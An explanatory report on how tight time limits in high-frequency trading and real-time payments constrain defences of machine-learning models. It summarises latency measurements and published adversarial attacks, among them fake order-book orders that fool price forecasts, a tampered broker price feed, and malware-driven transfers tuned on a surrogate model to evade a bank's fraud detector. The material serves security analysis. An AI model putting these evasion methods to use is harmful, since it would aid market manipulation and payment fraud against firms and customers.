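# How Tight Time Limits Constrain the Defence of Machine-Learning Models in Algorithmic Trading and Real-Time Payments

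## How models decide trades and payments, and how they can be fooled

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares and other financial instruments, deciding at least some details of each order, such as its price or timing, with little or no human involvement. Payment companies use programs to estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent while the customer waits at a till or checkout page. The program then lets the payment through, stops it or asks for more proof of identity. In both businesses, the program often contains a machine-learning model fitted to past examples, whereas older programs followed only rules that people wrote. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, said it covered AI in a briefing to national supervisors because of the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" (ESMA, 2026).

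Trading models and fraud models both face people who gain from their errors, such as a rival trader who wants a program to buy at the wrong moment or a thief with a stolen card number. Engineers know several ways to make a model harder to fool, but the most direct ones require extra computation on every input, which takes time. A trading program may have only microseconds (millionths of a second) to respond, and a fraud model tens or hundreds of milliseconds (thousandths of a second), so trading firms and payment companies both have to work out how much protection fits into the time available.

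### From market data to an order

An exchange keeps an order book for each share it trades, listing unfilled buy and sell orders by price. These are limit orders, in which a trader names the highest price they will pay or the lowest they will accept. As Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), a trade happens when the highest buy price reaches the lowest sell price. The matched orders then leave the book. Orders at the same price usually trade in order of arrival.

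Anyone who takes the exchange's data feed can watch the order book change. A forecasting model can process each submission, cancellation and execution message as it arrives, or use periodic snapshots of the total number of shares waiting at each price. Most recent deep-learning models for order books use snapshots, according to *Event History Over Scale* (2026), a study of compact models that process the individual messages.

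Goldblum and colleagues built a deliberately simple system of the snapshot kind, and its steps show how a trade comes about. The program first boils the book down to one number. For the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices it computes the size-weighted average (SWA),

SWA = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₂₀s₂₀) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀),

where p is a price and s is the number of shares waiting at that price. Suppose there is only one price on each side: buyers want 300 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 100 at $9.02. The average is then (300 × 9.00 + 100 × 9.02) / 400 = $9.005. The program repeats the calculation for every hundredth of a second, so a minute of trading becomes a row of 6,000 numbers. From that row the model predicts whether, ten seconds later, the price will have risen past a threshold, fallen past one, or stayed in between.

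A trading rule then turns the forecast into an order. The simplest rule places an order whenever a signal crosses a set level. Firms' actual rules are proprietary and also account for transaction costs, the order's place in the queue, delays and regulation. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA still counts a system supervised by a person as algorithmic trading if the program alone determined some parameters of the order.

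The forecasts are weak by the standards of most machine learning. The models that Goldblum and colleagues trained chose the right class 34 to 37 percent of the time, where random guessing would score 33.3 percent, and profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points. A firm can profit from an edge that small if it trades often enough. But a defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points could cost the firm most of that profit, even if the defence takes no time to run.

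High-frequency trading is the fastest form of algorithmic trading. *High-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, a glossary entry by the FCA, the British financial regulator, defines it by infrastructure meant to minimise delay (such as a server housed beside the exchange's own), a system that handles individual orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages. *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, an article of UK legislation, sets the threshold for a high rate at an average of only two messages a second in one instrument, or four across all instruments on a trading venue. Actual trading is far faster. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) describes trades within microseconds or milliseconds, and found no universal legal definition of the practice at the time.

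The need for speed has long limited which models traders could use. Linear models remained popular partly because they run quickly, and neural networks became practical only as hardware improved. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the order book and runs the model inside programmable network switches, with latency on the order of microseconds. Its predictions improve when ordinary servers share the work. *FINN-GL* (2025) points out that most papers on order-book models don't report how long the model takes to run, although two events in a fast market can be nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to microseconds apart. A model that is accurate in a paper may therefore be too slow for a fast trader to use.

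### From a tap to an approval

When a customer taps a card to pay, its chip computes a short code over the transaction data, using a secret key that only the card and its issuing bank hold. The terminal cannot check this code, so it forwards the code and the data to the issuing bank (*SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments*, 2025). The message passes through the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the card network. The issuing bank checks the card, the account and the available funds, applies its fraud controls, and approves or declines the payment within seconds (*SoK: Stablecoins in Retail Payments*, 2026). A valid code shows that the card is genuine but not that the person holding it is its owner, so the bank uses a fraud model to help judge that.

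The payment message contains little that separates a thief from a customer. The model also needs features, which are numbers that describe the circumstances, such as how many payments the card has made in the past hour or whether it has paid this shop before. Working these out from raw records for every payment would take too long, so companies use a feature store, which keeps the numbers ready and updates them as new transactions arrive. But a stored number can be out of date. A counter that lags by five seconds will miss a burst of payments made in that time, and, as *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out, the system then reports success although the decision is wrong.

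Several organisations may score the same payment. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, runs its own model first. That model assesses over 1,000 characteristics in less than 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, a 2023 engineering article. Visa analyses more than 500 data points for each transaction and passes a risk assessment to the cardholder's bank. The score draws on two years of account history, according to Visa's *Authorisation Solutions*.

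A payment system must then turn the model's score into an action. Stripe's current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, describes scores from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk, and Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more before they reach the card network. Rules can also send a payment to a human reviewer or request 3DS, a procedure in which the cardholder's bank asks the buyer to prove who they are. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe a similar arrangement from their work at Booking.com, where a decision system combines the model's output with rules that investigators write. They distinguish actions that delay the customer's request from those that do not. An investigator can cancel an order an hour later without delaying the request, but a fraudster has that hour to exploit the order.

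How much that hour matters depends on the kind of payment. Approving a card payment moves no money between banks. Settlement often follows one or two days later, and a cardholder who disputes a charge may get the money back through a chargeback, which leaves the merchant or payment processor with a fee and extra work. An instant payment is a bank transfer that reaches the recipient within seconds at any hour, and speakers at an industry webinar covered by The Paypers called such payments irrevocable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) gives the banks ten seconds from the moment the payer's bank receives the order. In that time, the payer's bank must check that the conditions are met and the funds are available, reserve or debit the amount, and send the transfer, and the recipient's bank must make the money available and confirm that it has done so. If no confirmation arrives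 in time, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account.

The same law eases that time limit in two ways. First, the payer's bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number before the payer can authorise the transfer, and therefore before the ten seconds begin. Second, for instant transfers, the law replaces screening both parties to each transfer against EU asset-freeze lists with checking each bank's own customers at least once a day. The old screening flagged a very large number of payments, most of them innocent, and banks rejected flagged instant transfers because nobody could clear them within seconds.

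### Latency, time budgets and slow cases

Latency is the time between a request for a decision and the answer. A time budget is the longest latency allowed for a decision or one of its stages. The decision path is the set of steps that must finish before the system sends an order or approves a payment. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) timed each stage of an anti-money-laundering system for instant payments, using simulated transactions and a self-imposed budget of 200 milliseconds. The system saves its logs and publishes its alerts outside the decision path, so a slow disk cannot delay a payment.

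Within the path, fetching the model's input features took a median of 1.84 milliseconds, and running the model took 0.42. Published speeds can mislead because they may leave out the time spent preparing inputs. *Event History Over Scale*, for example, measures only the model's computation on inputs prepared beforehand. That is a fair way to compare models, but a trader also has to wait for the preparation.

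A system's average response time can be well within its time limit even when many requests exceed that limit. Suppose a fraud check has a limit of 100 milliseconds. It checks 98 of every 100 payments in 20 milliseconds, but the other two need data from a busy server and take 400. The average is (98 × 20 + 2 × 400) / 100 = 27.6 milliseconds, yet at a million payments a day, 20,000 checks would run over the limit. Engineers therefore look at the p99 latency, the time within which a system answers 99 of every 100 requests, which here is 400 milliseconds.

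A decision that depends on many machines is more likely to be slow. *The Tail at Scale* (2013), an article about Google's services, gives the example of servers that typically answer in 10 milliseconds but take more than a second for one request in 100. If delays are independent, a request that needs answers from 100 such servers has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of taking more than a second, and one that needs answers from ten has almost a 10 percent chance. A fraud model that collects its features from several data stores has the same problem to a lesser degree.

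The median processing time can also fail to reflect a check that runs only on suspicious inputs. Abolfadl's system generated explanations only for the 98 payments out of 2,000 that raised an alert, so the median time for that stage was zero, while its p99 was 1.87 milliseconds. Adding up the p99 of each stage can overstate the p99 of the whole decision. In this system the sum was about 12.4 milliseconds, but the p99 of the whole decision was 7.97 milliseconds, because the slowest feature look-up and the slowest explanation occurred on different payments. Engineers therefore have to time the complete path with a new defence in place to learn how much delay it adds.

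The order book has already changed by the time a late trading order arrives. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) treats the fraud check as an extension of the payment path, where every added delay annoys the cardholder. A company can cap the delay by processing a payment without its fraud score, but then an attacker benefits from anything that makes the check fail. Stripe's documentation includes a sample record of a payment that went through even though an error prevented its risk evaluation.

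### Adversarial examples and what attackers know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this type of attack evasion, in which the attacker changes the input without changing the trained model.

In trading, an attacker can make such alterations directly by placing an order, which the exchange publishes and the victim's model takes as input. Fooling a camera is less direct, since a sticker placed on a road sign, for example, must still work when photographed. In the earlier example, an extra order to sell 400 shares at $9.02 raises the size-weighted average from $9.005 to $9.0125, although no shares have been traded. Human traders discovered this tactic long before machine learning. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to fake supply or demand,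 is called spoofing, and it has been illegal in the United States since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

A payment fraudster has less control over the input, because two years of account history are much harder to fake than the details of a purchase. The fraudster can still choose the shop, the amount and the time, and can imitate an ordinary buyer. Wickramanayake and colleagues mention fraudsters who put a few items in an online basket and remove them before buying something expensive.

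Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. For example, a thief can try stolen cards one after another to see which ones work. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. Goldblum and colleagues began with a white-box attack, which they called unrealistic because the attacker knew the victim's model and could see later market data. They then gave the attacker only stand-in models, trained on the same kind of market data, and a universal perturbation, which is a pattern of orders computed in advance to work on many inputs. NIST would call this attacker gray-box, meaning between white-box and black-box.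 Keeping a model secret only partly protects a trading firm, because rivals can learn from the same market data.

An attacker can spend days preparing an input that the firm must process within its time budget. The firm can run a check before the decision, when it can still stop a bad order or payment, but this delays every request, including legitimate ones. A check after the decision adds no latency, but by then the trade may be complete or the instant payment sent, and the firm can often only prevent the next loss. The firm can also prepare the model before deployment, for instance by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This adds little or no delay to each decision, but it takes computing time, may reduce accuracy, and relies on the firm having anticipated the attack.

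## How much time a decision has in trading and in payments

Time limits for automated financial decisions range from nanoseconds to seconds. One trading chip can start sending an order 13.9 nanoseconds after it receives the last piece of data it needs. European law gives two banks ten seconds to complete an instant transfer, about 700 million times as long.

The time available for defence also depends on who set the limit. A company that chose its own limit can lengthen it to fit in another check. A bank cannot lengthen a legal limit, but its competitors must meet the same one. A trading firm in a race has only the time its fastest rival takes to act.

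### Races for the same order

Suppose a trader is offering 1,000 shares of a British company at £10.00 when a jump in share-index futures in Chicago makes the shares worth £10.01. Whoever buys them all at the old price gains £10. Several fast firms see the jump and send orders to buy, while the trader tries to cancel the offer. Economists call it latency arbitrage when a firm profits by acting first on information that everyone has.

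The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If the first is an order for all 1,000 shares, that firm gets them. An order that arrives a microsecond later expires because no shares are left at £10.00, and the exchange rejects the cancellation as too late. If the cancellation had come first, both buyers would have got nothing. The second buyer gets shares only if the first ordered fewer than were on offer. A firm that is almost as fast as the winner therefore usually earns nothing from the race, just like a much slower firm.

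Normal market data show only changes to the order book, so they leave out orders and cancellations that arrived too late to succeed. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes these failed messages and which the British regulator had demanded under its legal powers. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days from August to October 2015. A single clock stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, accurately enough to compare arrival times to the microsecond.

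They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first. The cutoff was the time the exchange needed to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction in their data. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

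For the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races together took up about 0.043 seconds of the trading day, yet accounted for about 22 percent of its trading volume. The margins were so thin that small random delays inside the exchange's own systems changed the order in about 4 percent of races, so that the first message to reach the exchange lost.

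These margins also show roughly how many races a firm would lose by adding a defence. The median margin was 46 microseconds, so if the winner had spent that much longer checking its input, and nobody else had changed anything, it would have arrived behind the first loser in about half of the races. With an extra 200 microseconds, it would have arrived behind in about nine out of ten.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. But there were around 71,000 races a day across all the shares in the study. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how far apart two messages can be and still count as one race. It is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading at one exchange and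 leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where firms also race.

Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of race wins and more than 80 percent of race losses. Even the fastest firms therefore lose often, and most other participants hardly compete in races. An extra microsecond of delay mainly hurts a small group of firms.

### The microseconds inside a trading system

The margin between winner and loser is shorter than the time a firm takes to respond. That time includes the signal's trip from the exchange to the firm's computer, the decision, and the trip back. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that the most common gap between consecutive order-book events was about 29 microseconds. It attributes nearly all of that gap to the round trip, because a high-frequency system needs only a few microseconds to decide. A ten-microsecond check would therefore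 take longer than the decision it protects.

Extra work can also make later messages wait. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) analyses more than a year of data for one futures contract on the Chicago exchange CME. The exchange sends its data in packets, small bundles that usually describe a single event. During a burst of activity, events queue inside the exchange, and its publishing system releases at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. A program can keep up if it processes each packet within that time, but a slower one falls further behind with every packet in the burst.

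Maciejewski simulated how long packets would wait at programs of different speeds, using the real arrival times. When each packet took 16 microseconds to process, the p99 latency was about twice that, or 32 microseconds. Doubling the processing time to 32 microseconds raised the p99 latency to roughly 130 to 160 microseconds, four to five times the processing time. When the same number of packets arrived at random, the 16-microsecond program had no such slow cases. An engineer who tests a new check on evenly spread messages would therefore miss most of the added delay, which comes in bursts when the market is busiest.

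Maciejewski's receiver typically takes about one microsecond to update its copy of the order book, which leaves several microseconds to spare before a queue forms. If the trading model and the order run on the same processor core, they have to fit into that time too. Engineers can split a long chain of steps across several cores, so that only the slowest step determines whether packets queue. But a check on its own core still delays the order that depends on it, so a firm could add a 6-microsecond check without causing a queue and still lose races because of the delay.

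Specialised hardware is faster still. STAC (2024), a company that tests financial technology, tested a system built by Exegy and AMD that uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The minimum time from the last bit of incoming data needed for a decision to the first bit of the outgoing order was 13.9 nanoseconds, half the previous record for messages of the same size. But the benchmark contains "essentially no trading logic", as STAC (2020) wrote of an earlier test, so the record shows how fast data can enter and leave a machine. Running a model on the data would take more time.

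The time a London firm has to check news from Chicago depends on how much sooner it can receive and answer that news than its competitors, not on how long the news takes to arrive. Light needs about 21 milliseconds to make the trip, which is thousands of times longer than the usual winning margin, and no hardware can shorten that. But every firm in London has to wait for the news, and none can check data it doesn't yet have.

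### What a slower trader loses

For the many traders who don't take part in these races, a delay mostly means that some orders fail because the price has moved. *The Shadow Price of Latency* (Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2021) calculates what one such trader would pay to be faster, using records of the trader's orders to exchange US dollars and Japanese yen on LMAX Exchange, an electronic currency market, from December 2016 to March 2017. The trader placed each order at the price they had just seen, and the exchange cancelled it if the price got worse before the order arrived.

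The records didn't show the trader's delay, so the researchers inferred it. They considered hypothetical copies of the trader that sent the same orders with delays of 0 to 50 milliseconds, and used the order book to check which orders would have succeeded. The copies that matched the real success rate had an average delay of 20 milliseconds. At that delay, about 92 percent of orders went through. A copy with a delay of about 2.3 milliseconds would have completed 98.9 percent.

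The trader could reach the same 98.9 percent without getting any faster, by accepting a slightly worse price when necessary. The cost of doing so gives an upper limit on what the extra speed is worth. Over the four months, the worse prices would have cost 6.53 million yen. But the trader would also have gained 3.94 million yen from orders that arrived late and found a better price. A fast trader would have gained only 0.38 million yen this way, because prices have less time to improve. The value of the speed is therefore

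6.53 − 3.94 + 0.38 = 2.97 million yen,

or about $30,000. Market participants told the researchers that the necessary equipment and a place beside the exchange's servers would cost more than that.

A defence that took a millisecond would therefore have cost this trader little. But the estimate assumes that a faster trader would have sent the same orders, and Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt point out that the trader may have avoided profitable trades that needed more speed. The estimate covers only the cost of latency to an existing strategy and leaves out what a firm could earn by entering the races.

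How much time a model has also depends on how far ahead it predicts. The simple trading models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked forecast prices ten seconds ahead. DataRobot, which sells machine-learning software, gives one to ten seconds as typical for market making, in which a firm continually offers both to buy and to sell. *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that needs 4.0 milliseconds per forecast, or 2 percent of its shortest horizon, so that horizon is about 200 milliseconds. A one-millisecond check would take 0.5 percent of that horizon but only 0.01 percent of a ten-second one. A firm that added such a check would lose every race, because one millisecond is twice the longest gap that counts as a race in the London study.

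Programs that spread a large order over minutes or hours have even more time to decide how much to trade. Some could wait for a language model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) report in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that a small language model takes an average of 1.68 seconds to reason through a financial question on a current Nvidia chip.

The percentages understate the risk to slow strategies. Much of a predicted price move may happen at the start of the forecast period, particularly if other firms have made the same forecast. Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt cite two studies, one of US Treasury bonds and one of Nasdaq's Nordic markets, in which information from the order book lost value as latency increased. The loss was rapid in the Treasury study. Firms using a ten-second forecast can therefore still race for the first good order. A firm can reduce the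 problem by using a slower, better-protected model to decide whether to buy or sell at all, and a simple, fast program to time the individual orders within limits set by that model.

### Where a payment's 250 milliseconds go

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of decision times at Ant International, which processes payments for merchants in Asia and elsewhere. The company's fraud check on a card payment must finish within 250 milliseconds.

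First, a feature platform calculates the numbers that describe the current payment. It also fetches earlier transactions by the user, card and device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and looks up a stored summary of the user's links to other users. Next, the model uses this data to calculate a risk score. The model service has a budget of 120 milliseconds, and in operation it took 46.66 milliseconds on average, with a p99 latency of 80.16 milliseconds. Finally, another program combines the score with the company's rules to decide what to do with the payment. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same service figures, so the two papers provide only one measurement, from one company.

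If history retrieval takes 60 milliseconds and the model uses its full 120, that leaves 70 milliseconds for the other features, communication between the systems and the final decision. Fetching data takes about as long as running the model. A defence that needs more data, such as a check of the recipient's history, may therefore take longer than one that does more computing on data already at hand.

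The model service finishes 99 of 100 requests with about 40 milliseconds to spare. A defence that ran the model twice in sequence would take about 93 milliseconds on average, which is still within the 120-millisecond limit. But if something such as a busy processor slows both runs, a payment at the 99th percentile would take about 160 milliseconds. Ant would then have to run both copies in parallel, give the model a larger share of the 250 milliseconds, or accept more late scores.

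Ant has used its time budget mainly to improve accuracy. From June to October 2026, it randomly assigned 30 percent of its platform's payments to the new model or to one of two older ones. All three could intervene in the same small share of payments. Losses as a share of payment value were 37.88 percent lower with the new model than with the company's earlier decision-tree system. A defence that needed some of the same milliseconds would have to be weighed against gains of that size, which are easier to measure than prevented attacks.

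Ant sets its own time budget, so it can change it. *TitAnt* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) described a fraud detector at Ant Financial, the group from which Ant International grew. The detector made its predictions in "mere milliseconds" and interrupted payments it classified as fraudulent. The newer model alone takes tens of milliseconds, and the company evidently considers the better predictions worth the extra time.

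### Time limits on card payments and instant transfers

A fraud check like Ant's is only part of a card customer's wait, because the issuing bank then runs its own checks. Each company has its own time limit, so if every company along the path added 100 milliseconds for a defence, each limit would still look reasonable, but the customer would notice the combined delay.

The card network's rules set a maximum time for the issuing bank to answer. This limit is contractual, so the network can change it, but a bank that wants to issue the network's cards has to accept it. Processors and banks give their fraud models much less time than the limit allows, mainly to avoid annoying customers at the till or losing them at an online checkout.

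Regulation (EU) 2024/886 limits instant transfers in euros to ten seconds, which is 40 times Ant's time budget for a card payment. However, the two banks have to share those ten seconds, and the fraud check is only one of the steps that must fit within them. If the payer's bank could set aside just one second for its fraud model, a model as fast as Ant's could run about 20 times in a row. By this measure, a bank that sends instant transfers has more time for defences than a card processor. It also needs them more, because it can rarely get the money back.

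The ten-second legal limit applies to every transfer, whereas a company may be content to meet its own target for 99 of 100 answers. A bank that met the legal limit for 99.9 percent of a million daily transfers would still break it 1,000 times a day. It therefore has to plan for its slowest transfers and leave a margin for delays at the other bank, which it doesn't control.

A bank can also do some work before the ten seconds begin, as it does when it checks the recipient's name. The bank can start to assess the device, the login and a new recipient while the customer is still filling in the form. The only limit on these early checks is how long the customer is willing to wait. However, the amount and the final confirmation come late, and a fraudster can keep everything else looking normal until then.

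### When the answer comes late

Every time limit needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. A payment company can approve the payment without a score, decline it, or fall back on a simpler check. Which option is cheapest depends on how many of the payments that miss the limit are fraudulent.

In the earlier example, a company handles a million payments a day and 20,000 of them miss their deadline. Suppose the average payment is $50, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the company loses 50 cents of income for each genuine customer it turns away. If it approves all the late payments, it can expect 20 frauds and a loss of $1,000. If it declines them all, it turns away 19,980 genuine customers and loses $9,990, about ten times as much.

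The calculation assumes that fraud is as common among late payments as among others. In this example, declining late payments becomes cheaper than approving them once more than about 1 percent are fraudulent (0.50 / (50 + 0.50)). A fraudster who learns how to slow the check down can push the share well above that. A company that approves late payments by default therefore needs to monitor how many there are and who makes them, and switch to another rule when the pattern changes.

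With a fallback, a company doesn't have to approve everything or decline everything. It can keep a small model or a few fixed rules that need no slow data, and use them to approve small payments to familiar shops, ask some other buyers for proof of identity, and decline the rest. Visa and Mastercard also have a fallback, called stand-in processing, in which they can answer for an issuing bank that doesn't respond in time. The network follows instructions the bank has left for such cases, but it misses whatever the bank's own live checks would have found. An attacker may be able to trigger a fallback on purpose, so it needs the same testing against attacks as the main model.

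With an instant transfer, the payer's bank must send the money or refuse within the time limit, unless another rule allows it to hold the payment. If the recipient's bank doesn't confirm the transfer in time, the payer's bank must by law restore the payer's account.

In trading, doing nothing is a safe fallback only for a firm that has no orders waiting in the book. Such a firm can discard a forecast that is too old, and if it buys late, a limit order keeps it from paying too much. A market maker always has orders waiting, and if it cancels them too late, a faster firm trades at the old price. In the London data, about 90 percent of races ended with a successful order to trade and only about 10 percent with a successful cancellation.

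A firm could respond by checking new orders thoroughly and letting cancellations through at once. That would preserve its quickest way to avoid a bad trade at little risk, since a cancellation can't buy or sell anything. A rival could still exploit this approach by sending misleading orders that prompt the firm to withdraw its offers.

### Who can change the limits

The table sorts the limits by origin.

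| Limit | Time | Origin | Who could relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light travelling from Chicago to London | about 21 milliseconds | physics | nobody |
| Usual winning margin in a London share race (2015) | 5–10 microseconds | competition, under the exchange's rules | the exchange or its regulator |
| Shortest gap between CME data packets | about 7.5 microseconds | the exchange's equipment | the exchange |
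| Delay of the currency trader on LMAX | 20 milliseconds on average | the trader's choice | the trader |
| Ant International's fraud check | 250 milliseconds, of which 120 for the model | company choice | the company |
| Stripe's fraud model | under 100 milliseconds | company choice | the company |
| Issuing bank's answer to a card payment | seconds | the card network's rules | the network |
| Instant transfer in euros | 10 seconds | law | EU lawmakers |

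Some of these origins overlap. Firms race because they compete, but a microsecond decides the result only because the exchange handles orders one at a time and rewards the first. Aquilina and colleagues argue that an exchange could end such races by collecting orders for a short time and matching them together, and some exchanges have considered deliberate delays known as speed bumps. Both changes are physically possible. Competition also partly limits a payment company's choice, since a shop may move to a processor with a faster checkout.

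How much a firm loses to competitors by adding a defence also depends on where the time limit comes from. A bank that uses three of its ten seconds for fraud checks loses little to a bank that uses one, as long as both transfers arrive on time. A payment company that adds 30 milliseconds may lose a few impatient customers. In trading, a firm that adds 30 microseconds loses many races to rivals that added nothing. It would lose far fewer if every firm had to run the same check, but only an exchange or a regulator could require that.

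## Attacks on trading and payment models

A check that makes a trading firm lose races to trade, or a payment company lose customers, is worth running only if it stops an attack that someone could carry out. Researchers have fooled trading and fraud models many times on recorded or simulated data, but they have often given the attacker knowledge or access that a real attacker would struggle to get.

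### Fake orders in the order book

Goldblum and colleagues tested how few added orders could spoil a price forecast. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a plain neural network and an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series of values in order. The attacker could add orders only in whole shares and only at the ten best buy and sell prices. A simulator kept each added order in the book until a trade took place at its price.

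The first attacker knew the model and could see the whole minute of data in advance. The table shows each model's accuracy before and during this attack, and the average value of the orders in a successful attack.

| Share | Linear model | Plain network | LSTM | Value of the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 34.7% → 16.7% | 36.6% → 7.2% | 36.4% → 21.8% | $10,000–27,000 |
| General Electric | 36.4% → 19.5% | 36.9% → 9.9% | 35.7% → 20.6% | $13,000–35,000 |
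| Nvidia | 34.2% → 29.0% | 35.7% → 27.6% | 37.1% → 35.6% | $5,000–54,000 |

The attacker needed this money to back the orders but spent almost none of it, because few orders traded within the minute. The average attack cost less than a dollar. In Ford's order book, the orders that fooled the plain network made up only 0.4 percent of the shares. Random orders with a budget of more than $2 million lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, so the damage came from the choice of price and timing rather than the amount.

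The Nvidia models resisted attack because Nvidia shares cost about $180 each, against $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. An attacker who can add only whole shares can therefore change the size-weighted average only in coarse steps, and cannot make the small, precise changes that fooled the Ford models. Goldblum and colleagues expect other expensive, thinly traded shares to be similarly hard to attack, at least when the model uses this kind of average.

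The second attacker used a universal perturbation computed from past data. It alternated between fake supply and fake demand to make the model predict a particular price move. The researchers counted how often it changed a correct forecast of some other outcome into the one the attacker wanted. A perturbation computed on the plain network for Ford did so in 36 percent of cases on that network, 12 percent on the linear model and 40 percent on the LSTM, which the attacker had never used. The LSTM had seemed the most robust model under the first attack, so that attack had probably failed to find its weaknesses, and a defence that stops one attack may likewise fail against another.

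Any trader can place orders, so the second attack needs no break-in. But the experiment replayed old data, in which no other trader could react to the fake orders or trade against them. The pattern also began exactly when the model's minute of input began, and an outsider wouldn't know when that was. The researchers measured wrong forecasts, not profits. To make money, an attacker would need the victim to place a large enough order based on the forecast, and would then have to trade before anyone else took advantage.

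### A price feed altered by 0.02 percent

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, changed the prices on their way to the trader instead. They doubted that fake orders would work in busy shares, where the book may have changed completely by the time the orders arrive. (Goldblum and colleagues, who didn't simulate such delays, had most success with the more heavily traded shares.)

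Their three neural networks used 25 minutes of minute-by-minute prices and trading volumes to predict whether the share price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The predictions were correct about two-thirds of the time. The researchers then computed a universal perturbation from 120 samples from three trading days in January 2018 and added it to data from the following six weeks. The perturbation changed prices by about 0.02 percent, or 4 cents on a share worth $141.

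Under attack, the models predicted a rise more than 92 percent of the time on average across five large American companies. The price rose in half of the test samples, so the attack worked mostly by turning predictions of a fall into predictions of a rise. Random changes of the same size as the attack's moved the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points. The attack's effect weakened over the weeks and was smallest in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply.

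A perturbation computed for one network worked about as well on the other two, with success rates of 93 to 95 percent in tests on IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the data-preparation code that all three networks shared. Traders who download the same free software would also share such a weakness.

The study considers three attackers: a hacker who intercepts one trader's data, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has broken into a broker's systems. The last two could mislead every customer who gets prices from that broker. All three need far more access than someone who only places orders. They could use that access to do cruder damage, but victims and regulators might mistake a 0.02 percent change for a routine data error.

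Nehemya and colleagues attacked networks that used minute-by-minute prices from an online broker. Although their paper describes its target as high-frequency trading, firms that race for orders in microseconds react to individual order-book messages, so they are unlikely victims. A trader with a five-minute forecast has plenty of time to compare prices from two brokers, a defence the researchers suggest. It costs money, and untampered feeds sometimes disagree, but an attacker would have to tamper with both. The researchers had less success with an automatic detector and with retraining the model.

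### Days to prepare, microseconds to respond

In both attacks, the attacker does the heavy computing in advance. To make one pattern of orders, Goldblum and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 recorded minutes and calculated five adjustments for each minute, or 50,000 in all. Ordinary trading software can then carry out the attack by sending a prepared list of orders, timed to the hundredth of a second. Nehemya's attacker only has to add stored numbers to the prices as they pass.

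A trading program with only a few microseconds can't repeat the attacker's search to check whether the current order book contains such a pattern. Even a trader with minutes may not know what to look for, because the attacker can compute a new pattern overnight.

But preparing an attack in advance also has disadvantages. Because the pattern must work on future data, the attacker can't tailor it to conditions at the time of the attack, and it becomes less effective when the market changes. Each use also leaves a trace in the firm's records. After the market closes, the firm can study these records with as much computing time as the attacker had, and change the model before the next day.

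### Evading a bank's fraud model

A thief can change some of the features a bank's fraud model uses, such as the number of transfers in the past week, only by making transfers. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) built an attack around this constraint in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. They added simulated frauds to real records of a bank's online transfers and trained or set up six detectors, including BankSealer, which the bank used.

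The attacker had put malware on the victim's device and could see a month of past transfers and send new ones. The attacker also had an older set of the bank's data and used it to train a stand-in for the bank's detector. Before each theft, the attacker tried different amounts and times on the stand-in and sent only transfers that it accepted.

The best detector was a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees. It had caught 96 percent of ordinary simulated frauds but missed 60 to 63 percent of the attacker's transfers. A simple linear detector missed 98 to 100 percent of those transfers, and BankSealer missed 75 to 95 percent. These last two results are weaker evidence of the attack's effectiveness, because the linear detector had caught only 46 percent of ordinary frauds and BankSealer only 12 percent.

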